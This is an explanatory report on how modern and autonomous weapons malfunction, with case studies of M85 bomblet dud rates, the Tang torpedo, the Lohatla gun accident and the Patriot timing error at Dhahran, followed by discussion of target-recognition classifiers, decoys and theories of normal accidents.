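# Malfunction in Modern Weapons and What Operators of Autonomous Weapons Need to Know

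## What counts as a malfunction, and what makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon malfunctions when it does not work as intended, whether the cause is a part, the software or the design. For example, a rifle may jam, or a missile may turn toward the wrong ship. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the person who activates it may have no later chance to catch an error.

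Some automation is ordinary in modern weapons. Navigation, obstacle avoidance and target identification can all run without human input, and Conn (2025) points out that an error in one such component can cause errors in another because they use one another's output. For instance, if a satellite receiver reports the wrong position, the software searches the wrong area and the warhead explodes in the wrong place, even though the software and warhead both worked.

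### Sorting out a bad strike

Many malfunctions hurt nobody. A bomb that fails to explode has malfunctioned, but the people below are safer for it, at least until someone disturbs the bomb. Some of the best-known mistakes in recent wars also happened without a weapon malfunctioning. In *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI*, the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem attributes the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and the drone strike on civilians in Kabul in 2021 to faulty intelligence, flawed procedures, cognitive biases or some mixture of these.

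So a second term is necessary. An unintended engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the users did not mean to attack, whether or not the weapon malfunctioned. The US Department of Defense also separates malfunctions from unintended engagements in its directive on autonomous weapons. In the passages that Scharre (2023) annotates, the department asks for weapons robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small, and for safeguards that match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

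An invented case shows how the sorting works. An army sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, against enemy air-defence radars. A commander decides to use it. A maintainer, the person who inspects and repairs the weapon and loads its software, has prepared it for flight. The operator, who sets, activates, supervises or stops the weapon, enters a search area, a flight time and a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. Here the profile is a radar signal with a certain frequency and pulse pattern. An hour later a harbour worker is dead. That could have happened in four ways:

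- **Malfunction.** A cracked connector garbles the signal from the harbour's traffic radar, the munition's computer registers a match, and the munition dives on the traffic radar.
- **Wrong use.** The connector is sound, but the operator has loaded a profile for the open sea that takes in almost every radar in the band. The munition does exactly what the operator set it to do.
- **Unforeseen situation.** The operator has loaded the right profile. The harbour authority, however, has bought a surplus military radar of the enemy's own make to watch the shipping, and its signal fits the profile perfectly.
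- **Lawful attack, bad outcome.** The enemy has put a real air-defence radar at the end of the harbour wall. The commander knew that a worker might be near, judged the radar important enough to go ahead, and the munition hit it.

The cracked connector, the wrong profile and the surplus radar all lead to an unintended engagement. The strike on the harbour wall is not one, because the munition hit the object the commander meant to hit. Van Benthem defines the term more broadly, to include any engagement whose manner or consequences the attacker neither wanted nor foresaw as virtually certain. On her definition, the worker's death could make the harbour wall strike an unintended engagement too. Distinguishing these cases matters because they need different remedies. Inspecting connectors would not stop an operator from confusing two profiles, and better training would not have revealed the harbour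 authority's purchase.

The surplus radar is the difficult case. If a design flaw counts as a malfunction, someone could fairly say that the makers designed a bad profile. Whether they did depends on what they promised the weapon would do. If they specified it for use near civilian ports, the strike is a malfunction of design. If they specified it for empty desert, the weapon worked as designed in a place they had not considered. The line is harder to draw for software that has learned to recognise targets from example images, because nobody wrote down in detail what should count as a match.

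Whether the attack on the harbour wall was lawful is a matter for international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, which binds the people who use weapons and not the weapons themselves. Three of its duties come up whenever a strike goes wrong:

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, or at civilian objects.
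- Proportionality: attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must take feasible steps to spare civilians.

A civilian's death does not by itself prove that anyone broke these duties.

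### Selecting and engaging a target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, gives the most practical definition of an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. A person activates the weapon, and information from its surroundings then triggers the use of force. Its sensors detect heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radio signal, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

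"Engaging" a target means applying force to it. The meaning of "selecting" is less clear, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no authoritative account of it. Suppose an operator sends a weapon to find a certain type of enemy vehicle and it finds one. The operator chose the type, and the weapon chose the particular vehicle. If selection covers both steps, no weapon selects entirely on its own. If it covers only the second, the weapon does select on its own, but the definition leaves out the human decision that shaped the result.

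On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems by consensus. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the characterization covers weapons and other technical parts "operating together" if the whole is "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and attacking it with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ICRC's definition does not require loss of life, so it plainly covers a gun that shoots down missiles.

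The scope of the text depends heavily on the word "capable". Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair said, according to a United Nations meeting transcript, that the word refers to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. On that reading, the text covers a weapon with an automatic mode even while its crew operates it by hand. The chair also addressed Sari's puzzle, explaining that the characterization covers a weapon if the people carrying out an attack set only a category of target and the weapon works out which objects belong to it, but not if they have determined the targets themselves, such as one particular formation that they have identified.

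A missile that a gunner locks onto one tank is not autonomous, even though it steers itself after launch, but a missile sent to hit any tank in the valley is. States disagreed about the cases in between, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland objected that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and farther the weapon travels, so an exception for targets picked in advance could exempt risky systems. Bangladesh wanted the exception to read "a group of specific targets" instead of "a specific group of targets", so that a human would have to determine every target in the group. Ireland's objection is strong, because a gunner's assessment of a tank is still good after twenty seconds of flight but may be of little use after two hours.

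The words "operating together" also leave unclear which equipment belongs to the weapon system. Earlier drafts described components as "functionally integrated", which Sari reads as excluding, for example, a military weather station whose data a missile battery can use but does not need. The looser wording may include distant sensors and computers that only supply data to the weapon. If it does, a fault in one of them counts as a fault in the weapon system, even though the operator may never have seen that equipment.

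The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes weapons that automate only navigation or the tracking of a target that a human has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support systems, which are computer tools that recommend targets to people but apply no force. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous, and a pressure plate that triggers it is enough.

### From mines to drones that recognise targets

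After activation, a person may approve each strike, supervise with the power to stop the weapon, or be absent.

| Weapon | What triggers the strike | Human role after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Weight, contact or the nearness of a person or vehicle | Absent |
| Close-in ship gun, such as the American Phalanx | Radar track of a fast incoming object | Supervising |
| Air-defence missile system, such as the American Patriot | Radar track that the computer classes as hostile | Approving in one mode, supervising in another |
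| Radar-hunting loitering munition, such as the Israeli Harpy | Radar signal that fits the profile | Absent |
| Loitering munition with a video link, such as the Israeli HAROP | The operator's choice on the screen, or a radar signal | Approving, or absent when it homes on radar alone |
| Drone with learned target recognition | Image that the software matches to a learned class | Approving if a pilot picks the target; supervising or absent if the drone searches for itself |

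Autonomous weapons are not very new. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the US have adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. Such weapons have stayed fairly uncontroversial because of how armed forces use them. The ICRC notes that they typically attack missiles, radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human supervises almost all of them in real time. The main exception is mines, which armed forces used with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led states to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty.

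Drones with learned target recognition are the hardest to classify as autonomous or not. The same aircraft may follow a vehicle that its pilot has marked or search for vehicles on its own, and the difference may be a software setting. The wreckage does not show which mode was in use. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information often does not show how far a human took part in a given attack. Any count of autonomous strikes so far may therefore be unreliable.

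### Reliable, predictable, understandable

Reliability is how often a weapon performs as intended under stated conditions. Predictability is how well its users can anticipate what it will do in given circumstances, and understandability is how well a person can grasp why it behaves as it does. People often confuse the three, and the example of a hypothetical drone that has learned to recognise tanks shows why they should be kept separate.

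The drone is reliable in the desert, where it finds and hits the tank in 97 of 100 trials. The army then moves it to a snowy front where nobody has tested it, so the crews cannot predict what it will do. After a winter of trials, they know that it does not attack tanks covered in snow and regularly dives at tractors with a raised front loader. The drone is now unreliable but quite predictable, and a commander can keep it away from farms. Nobody knows why it attacks tractors, though, so the crews can only guess how it will respond to a snowplough, which no trial included. If they understood the cause, they might be able to work out the answer without a trial.

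A reliability figure also covers several steps. According to the ICRC, a good result requires a target profile that actually describes a military objective, a sensor that reads the scene accurately, software and triggering parts that respond properly, and a strike that lands where it should. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all four succeed about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). Failures in linked components are often not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict because the enemy will try to hack, jam and deceive them.

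The ICRC goes furthest on understandability. It holds that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing, and wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons. States have been more cautious. The September text contains none of the words predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists among the late cuts. The text did keep a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the chair's summary in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

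There is a reasonable case that autonomous weapons pose an old problem. Van Benthem observes that a bullet, too, is beyond the shooter's control once fired, and that someone may step into its path. Mines have struck the wrong people for generations. On this view, autonomy makes existing hazards larger, and the usual remedies of testing, training and restraint still apply.

The opposing case starts from what the user knows. A rifleman knows roughly what can spoil a shot, such as wind, air pressure or the shape of the bullet, but van Benthem worries that users of an opaque system may have no comparable list. The ICRC adds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. It thinks this creates difficulties that are absent, or much smaller, when a person picks the target, time and place.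 Does autonomy add hazards of its own, or does it only enlarge those that weapons have always carried?

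## How weapons malfunction: parts, software and target recognition

Even weapons without autonomy fail in ways their users do not expect, sometimes killing them. A faulty mechanical part causes the simplest failures. Software can fail while every mechanical part works. A trained target-recognition model can fail even when no part is broken and the code has no errors, which makes it harder to repair.

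### Bomblets that do not explode

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets. Each bomblet has its own fuze, and some fuzes fail, leaving unexploded bomblets on the ground until someone clears or disturbs them. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Humanity & Inclusion (2026) attributes 117 of those casualties to remnants and the rest to attacks.

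Estimates of how often bomblets fail to explode vary widely. Some manufacturers claim 2 to 5 per cent, while mine clearance specialists often report 10 to 30 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). The gap became a public dispute in 2023, when the United States sent Ukraine artillery shells that hold 72 bomblets each. The Pentagon said it was choosing shells with a failure rate of 2.35 per cent or less. The Sun Journal's *Biden approves cluster munition supply to Ukraine* (2023) reported that a defence official would not disclose how, when or where the tests took place, or whether they involved firing real shells. The New York Times put the rate at 14 per cent or more in real conditions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances*. Norwegian People's Aid, which still clears the same kinds of bomblet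 from older wars, estimates a rate of at least 20 per cent in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*. Firing 100 of these shells would leave at most about 170 duds by the Pentagon's figure and at least 1,440 by Norwegian People's Aid's.

The best field evidence concerns the M85, an Israeli bomblet that many states regarded as the most reliable of its kind. If it does not explode on landing, a self-destruct device should set it off after a short delay. Manufacturers and several governments claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent. When the British Army fired 102,802 of them in southern Iraq in 2003, its commanders assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent, which would have left about 760 duds. Nobody had kept systematic records, so the main evidence was the memory of a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there. He remembered finding two to four duds for each shell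 of 49 bomblets, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total.

Duds could be counted properly after Israel used M85 bomblets in southern Lebanon in 2006. For *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) worked with a clearance team that searched strike sites on and below the surface. Because the Israeli army had not released its firing records, they calculated the number of bomblets from the empty shell casings and base parts on the ground, at 49 bomblets to a shell. One site had at least 19 duds from at most 196 bomblets, another had 17 from 147, and a third had 6 from 49, which are failure rates of roughly 10 to 12 per cent. The three sites had 42 duds in total, compared with the four or so that a 1 per cent failure rate would have left.

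King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample excludes strikes in which every bomblet exploded, because clearance teams heard about a site only when someone had found duds there. Another organisation estimated a dud rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent at a different site, though after a less thorough search. The three sites therefore do not give an average for the whole war. On the other hand, the figures are too low in that they leave out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened far too late. Duds from these shells are just as dangerous to a farmer, and including them raises the third site's rate from 12 to 25 per cent.

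As an M85 bomblet falls, a ribbon unfurls and the bomblet's spin helps to arm the fuze, which moves a small slide into place. In some of the duds, the shell had crimped the fuze while pushing the bomblets out. In others, the spin had broken a component, the ribbon had torn off, or a neighbouring bomblet had struck the fuze. If the slide does not move, neither the main fuze nor the self-destruct device can fire, so in these cases the backup failed too. When the gun crew uses a larger propellant charge, the shell spins faster and leaves more duds, so the same ammunition can have different failure rates at different ranges.

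Tests had missed much of this. Test ranges tend to have hard ground, on which the main fuze nearly always works, so the self-destruct device is rarely needed and its failures rarely show up. Some sources also quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent for the M85, which counts only duds that had finished arming. King and colleagues reject the distinction, because rough handling can arm an unarmed dud and then set it off. The M85 could therefore have a published hazardous dud rate of 0.06 per cent, a claimed overall dud rate of under 1 per cent and a measured rate of about 10 per cent at some sites.

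In 2025 Norwegian People's Aid reissued *M85*, its 2007 report, with a notice that no newer cluster munition changes its main conclusions and that no maker can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. The organisation campaigns against these weapons, so it is not neutral, but neither are the manufacturers, and it at least counts the unexploded bomblets it finds during clearance. The United States has had trouble meeting its own standard. In 2008 the Department of Defense ruled that cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 it reversed the rule and let senior commanders use older stocks in emergencies until it had enough replacements, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those older bomblets fail 2 to 14 per cent of the time, according to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30000 155mm cluster shells per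 year* (2025).

Even a low failure rate leaves many duds when the number of munitions is large. Norwegian People's Aid compares two versions of the same American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If both failed 10 per cent of the time, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles carrying bomblets would leave 47,500. A commander therefore cannot judge how dangerous the ground will be from the failure rate alone.

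### Torpedoes that circled back

A dud bomblet fails by doing nothing. Some mechanical failures instead turn a working weapon on the people who fired it.

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged transport in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo broke the surface, curved left and kept turning. The captain, Richard O'Kane, ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the submarine clear, but the torpedo hit the stern seconds later. Seventy-eight men died and nine survived. Another American submarine, the Tullibee, had probably sunk itself in the same way north of Palau in March 1944, and only one of its crew survived.

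A gyroscope steered the torpedoes of that period by moving the rudder when they drifted off course. If the rudder jammed or the gyroscope failed, the torpedo would turn in a circle and could hit the submarine that had fired it. No one knows which part failed in the Tang's torpedo, because the explosion destroyed the evidence.

Later torpedoes have a device that shuts them down or disarms them if they turn too far from their course. The device responds to the turn itself, so it works whether the rudder or the gyroscope is at fault, and engineers could design it without knowing which had failed. A safeguard that responds to dangerous movement, whatever the cause, also matters for a gun that may swing toward its own side.

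### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. Their crews were firing live ammunition at ground targets for the first time in the exercise. According to defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

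The first press accounts suggested a computer fault. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. ITWeb reported that the army was looking into a software glitch, and quoted Richard Young, the head of a defence company, who did not believe the fault was purely mechanical. Young said he had seen one of these guns run out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. His company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns, so he knew the subject but was not a neutral witness.

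The official account is quite different. Lekota said the crews had set all eight guns to manual that day. In that mode the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place, whereas in electric mode a computer keeps the gun within boundaries the crew sets in advance. In January 2008 a board of inquiry found that the cause was mechanical (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). The link between a selector lever for the hand-driven motor and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways had broken. Investigators then checked the army's 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. They also learned that a pin had failed on a gun in another country and that the manufacturer had never told South Africa. Like the board, the police investigation blamed neither software nor negligence (Engelbrecht, 2008, *Software acquitted*).

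This explains how the gun could come loose, but the announced findings do not explain why the clamp failed to hold the barrel. They also do not establish whether someone was already firing when the gun swung or whether the fault itself set off the burst. The length of the burst is uncertain too. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, which cannot be right, because a barrel of this gun fires only about nine shells a second. Engelbrecht later gave eight shells in two seconds.

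Young still thought someone had been negligent. He said the end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, appeared to be missing. If he was right, the accident happened because a pin broke and because the gun had no end-stops to make the break harmless. The board recommended redesigning the guns for safer handling.

Lohatla is therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because on the official account no computer chose a target or aimed the gun. It is better evidence that faults can develop without warning signs that crews would notice. The guns had each fired hundreds of rounds without trouble shortly before the accident, yet pins had sheared in about a fifth of the army's stock, which the crews could not have known from watching their guns work.

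### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people. A Patriot air-defence battery was guarding the nearby air base, but it launched no missiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported. The cause was an error in how the battery's computer converted time.

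GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, explains how the system should have worked. The radar first scans the sky and finds an object that looks like a Scud. From the object's speed and the time of the last detection, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the next look. It then examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud. If the time is wrong, the computer puts the range gate in the wrong place and doesn't find the missile.

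The Patriot's clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second, so after one minute it read 600. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. But computers store numbers in binary, and one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. It begins 0.000110011001100 and repeats forever. The computer could hold only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. In the 1992 article *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel calculated that the stored value was too small by about one part in a million.

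That is tiny, but the clock ran for days:

- Each tenth of a second came out too short by about 0.00000009537 seconds.
- The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- Multiplying the two gives an error of about 0.3433 seconds.

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift as the hours passed:

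| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to army officials, the Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by half or more. It had shifted that far after about 20 hours, and at 100 hours the shift was five times as large. GAO's distances for the shift imply that the Scud was moving at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a speed of 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift at 100 hours about 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud at either speed.

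This explanation puzzled Skeel because the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses to predict where a missile will be. If both clock readings are wrong by 0.3433 seconds, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other, so the old software should have worked well enough. He found that programmers had recently added a more accurate way of converting the time, to help the Patriot cope with fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they had not put it in all of them. The computer was now subtracting a time that was wrong by 0.3433 seconds from a nearly correct one, so the full error remained instead of cancelling out.

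Designers built the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected a battery to run for a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia, batteries ran for days in one place and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

The army had two weeks' notice, because on 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, officials could have calculated from that figure that the Patriot would stop tracking Scuds after about 20 hours. They did not, because they assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their batteries for so long. They did correct the software, and released the new version on 16 February.

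On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them that a software change was on its way. It did not specify how many hours counted as "very long", so a crew whose system had been running for 30 hours, or even 100, could reasonably have thought that the warning did not apply to them. Restarting the system reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have prevented the fault with little downtime. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on difficulty arranging wartime transport.

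American crews also had little chance of discovering the problem themselves. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. The US Army learned of the shift only because the Israelis used portable recorders.

The error certainly stopped the battery from trying to intercept the Scud, but a restart might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

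### How software learns to recognise a target

Programmers wrote every instruction the Patriot followed, including the faulty ones, whereas software that recognises a tank in a photograph learns from examples. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes this learning as training a statistical model on large amounts of data so that it gives useful results on new data.

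Typically, people collect many thousands of images and label each one "tank", "tractor" or "truck". The program, called a classifier, uses millions of adjustable numbers to assign a label to each image. A training procedure measures the errors and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce them, repeating this until the classifier performs well. Developers then test the classifier on images held back from training, and may report the share it labels correctly, such as 97 per cent, as its accuracy.

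That figure applies to images like the ones in the test. During training, the system can learn to use any feature that helps separate the labels, even one unrelated to tanks. Suppose most of the tank pictures come from a desert range in summer and most of the tractor pictures from green fields. Sandy ground then becomes a good clue that the vehicle is a tank. The held-back pictures come from the same collection, so the clue works on them too, and the test does not reveal the problem. The problem appears when the army encounters tanks in green fields or tractors on sand.

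This effect has been measured in satellite images. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to recognise 62 types of building and land use in images taken before 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 onward. The standard method was right about 53 per cent of the time overall, but only about 32 per cent in Africa, the worst region. Models since trained on much larger collections have done better on the same test, and the test did not involve military targets or attempts at concealment. The result still shows why one accuracy figure is not enough, because a user in Africa who relied on the overall figure would have greatly overestimated the classifier's accuracy there.

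Militaries have an extra difficulty because they cannot easily collect images of a war that has not happened. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel of UNIDIR: "there will always be more variability in the real-world data of the battlefield". Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a strange mistake in a 2020 video, in which an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software meant to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

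Soldiers can work around a mistake that testing has revealed, as with the drone that dived at tractors. Popular Science describes an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people. But if nobody had tested the sensor near radiators, soldiers would have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

### Why a confidence score can mislead

Classifiers usually give a score with each label, such as "tank, 98 per cent". It is risky to read this as a 98 per cent chance that the object is a tank, as an operator easily could, or to have a weapon rely on a minimum score to decide whether to attack.

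In a common design, the classifier first gives each label a raw number for how well the image fits it. A formula then turns the raw numbers into percentages that add up to 100. If the raw numbers are 6 for tank, 2 for tractor and 1 for truck, the formula gives tank 98 per cent. If the camera sees something that fits none of the labels, such as a collapsed shed, the raw numbers might all be low, say −2, −6 and −7. The formula still gives tank 98 per cent, because it uses only the differences between the raw numbers, and those are the same. The classifier can answer "none of these" only if its developers added that option and trained it on enough examples of other things.

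Developers can adjust a classifier's confidence scores so that, on test images, objects scored as 98 per cent likely to be tanks are tanks 98 per cent of the time. That helps, but the right adjustment depends on how common tanks are. A drone might flag 95 per cent of the tanks it sees and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the tractors. In a test with 100 of each, it flags 95 tanks and one tractor, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are right. In a farming valley with 100 tractors for every tank, it flags about one tractor for each tank, and slightly more than half of its alarms are wrong, even though its error rates for tanks and tractors haven't changed. The Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003 faced a similar imbalance, with more than 4,000 allied flights for every enemy missile.

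### Decoys and camouflage

Unfamiliar conditions can make the software fail, and in war the enemy will also try to cause failures. Camouflage hides a real target, for example by breaking up its outline or covering its hot engine. A decoy imitates a target so that the attacker wastes a weapon or hits the wrong place.

Decoys can fool people. In 1944, the Allies set out inflatable tanks in England to mislead German reconnaissance. But a classifier can also make mistakes that even a child would not. In one experiment that Popular Science describes, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the software identified the apple as an iPod. In another, they put tape on a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit sign to make the 3 look a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated toward 85. A person might also misread that sign, but would probably notice that 85 was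 an odd speed limit for the road.

An enemy who captures a drone, or obtains a similar classifier, can test thousands of painted patterns on a computer and keep the ones that most reduce the score for "tank". A pattern that works on the computer may fail outdoors, where distance, angle and light change. If it does work outdoors, it will probably work against every drone with the same software, and the drones will report nothing unusual. More training on camouflaged vehicles and decoys makes the classifier harder to fool until the enemy finds a new pattern.

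Deception can also hurt people whom nobody meant to attack. Holland Michel gives an example in which spoofing or bad data causes a reconnaissance drone to report wrongly that an area probably contains no civilians. Soldiers who act on the report may have no time to check it and no sign that they should.

### Faults that can be repaired and errors that remain

Simple weapons, like learned software, can have a permanent failure rate. An expert can pick up an M85 bomblet that failed to explode and often see exactly what broke, but knowing this does not stop the next one from failing. The parts are small, cheap and violently shaken, and a better design can lower the rate without bringing it to zero. The Lohatla pin was a more repairable mechanical fault, because once investigators knew what to look for, they could check all 48 guns and count the broken ones.

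The Dhahran error was even easier to fix. Programmers could add the conversion wherever it was missing, and every battery that received the new version would be free of the fault. Until then, any battery running the old version for long enough would have missed in the same way. Software faults can be hard to discover, but a correct repair lasts because code, unlike a new pin, does not wear out.

When a classifier mistakes tractors for tanks, the error is spread across millions of numbers that also produce its correct answers, so developers can't fix it by correcting a line of code. They can add pictures of tractors and retrain the classifier, which will probably make the mistake less frequent. But retraining may also change how it classifies trucks, so they have to test everything again. Some faults, such as a batch of mislabelled pictures or a broken camera, can be repaired in the ordinary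 way, but the classifier will still have an error rate after those repairs.

The bomblets' failure rate is easier to plan around than a classifier's error rate. If the Lebanese sites are representative, a commander who fires 10,000 M85s can expect about 1,000 duds and know roughly where they will lie. A classifier's errors cluster in particular situations. It may be right about every tractor for a month and then wrong about every tractor in one village, because the farmers there use a model with a raised front loader. Its average error rate could be lower than the bomblets' and still be a poor guide to its performance in that village.

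## What autonomy changes about the risk of accidents

A modern weapon can have a cracked connector or a badly trained classifier whether or not a person approves each shot. Autonomy could still make accidents worse by giving faults more chances to combine and by letting an accident go on for longer before anyone stops it. Researchers disagree about how far careful organisations can prevent faults from combining. Even a leading critic of the alarm about autonomous weapons concedes much of the argument that accidents could last longer.

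### Accidents made of small faults

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts interact in complex ways, so a fault in one place can upset something that seems unrelated. The parts are also tightly coupled, so each event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they happen only once in decades.

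His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. The defence analyst Scharre (2016) retells it with weapons in mind in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipework closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its warning light failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

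Engineers could have prevented any one of these faults, but Perrow's core argument is that they could not have listed in advance every way in which thousands of ordinary parts might fail together. Scharre thinks this applies to many modern weapons, and that war makes the problem worse because opponents hide their systems from each other. He compares this with the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes, partly because rival firms' trading programs reacted to one another. Investigators still dispute the main cause, but no firm could have tested its program against its competitors' secret ones, just as two hostile armies cannot test their drones against each other.

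Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because an accident seems to confirm it and twenty years without one may only mean that too little time has passed. The theory also doesn't specify how often accidents will happen, and a commander choosing between two weapons needs to know whether to expect an accident every year or every century.

### Crews that rarely have accidents

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous machinery with very few accidents, such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. They credit experienced operators, a habit of learning from near misses, and a flexible chain of command. Perrow had argued that tight coupling calls for central control, while complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, and that an organisation cannot have both. The researchers reply that these crews do have both, because authority moves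 to whoever best understands the problem and then moves back.

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the Thresher sank in 1963, the navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that checks each submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the navy had lost only one more, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. SUBSAFE probably accounts for some of the improvement, but some would surely have come anyway, since the earlier period includes some very primitive submarines.

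Scharre doubts that armed forces could copy this for every autonomous weapon. American submariners are a small and unusual community, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. An infantry brigade that receives drones in bulk will not inspect each one as thoroughly as the Navy inspects a submarine. Carrier crews also stay safe partly because someone notices that something looks odd and intervenes. If nobody can contact a weapon after launch, all the care has to come beforehand, so SUBSAFE's inspections would carry over better than the crews' alertness.

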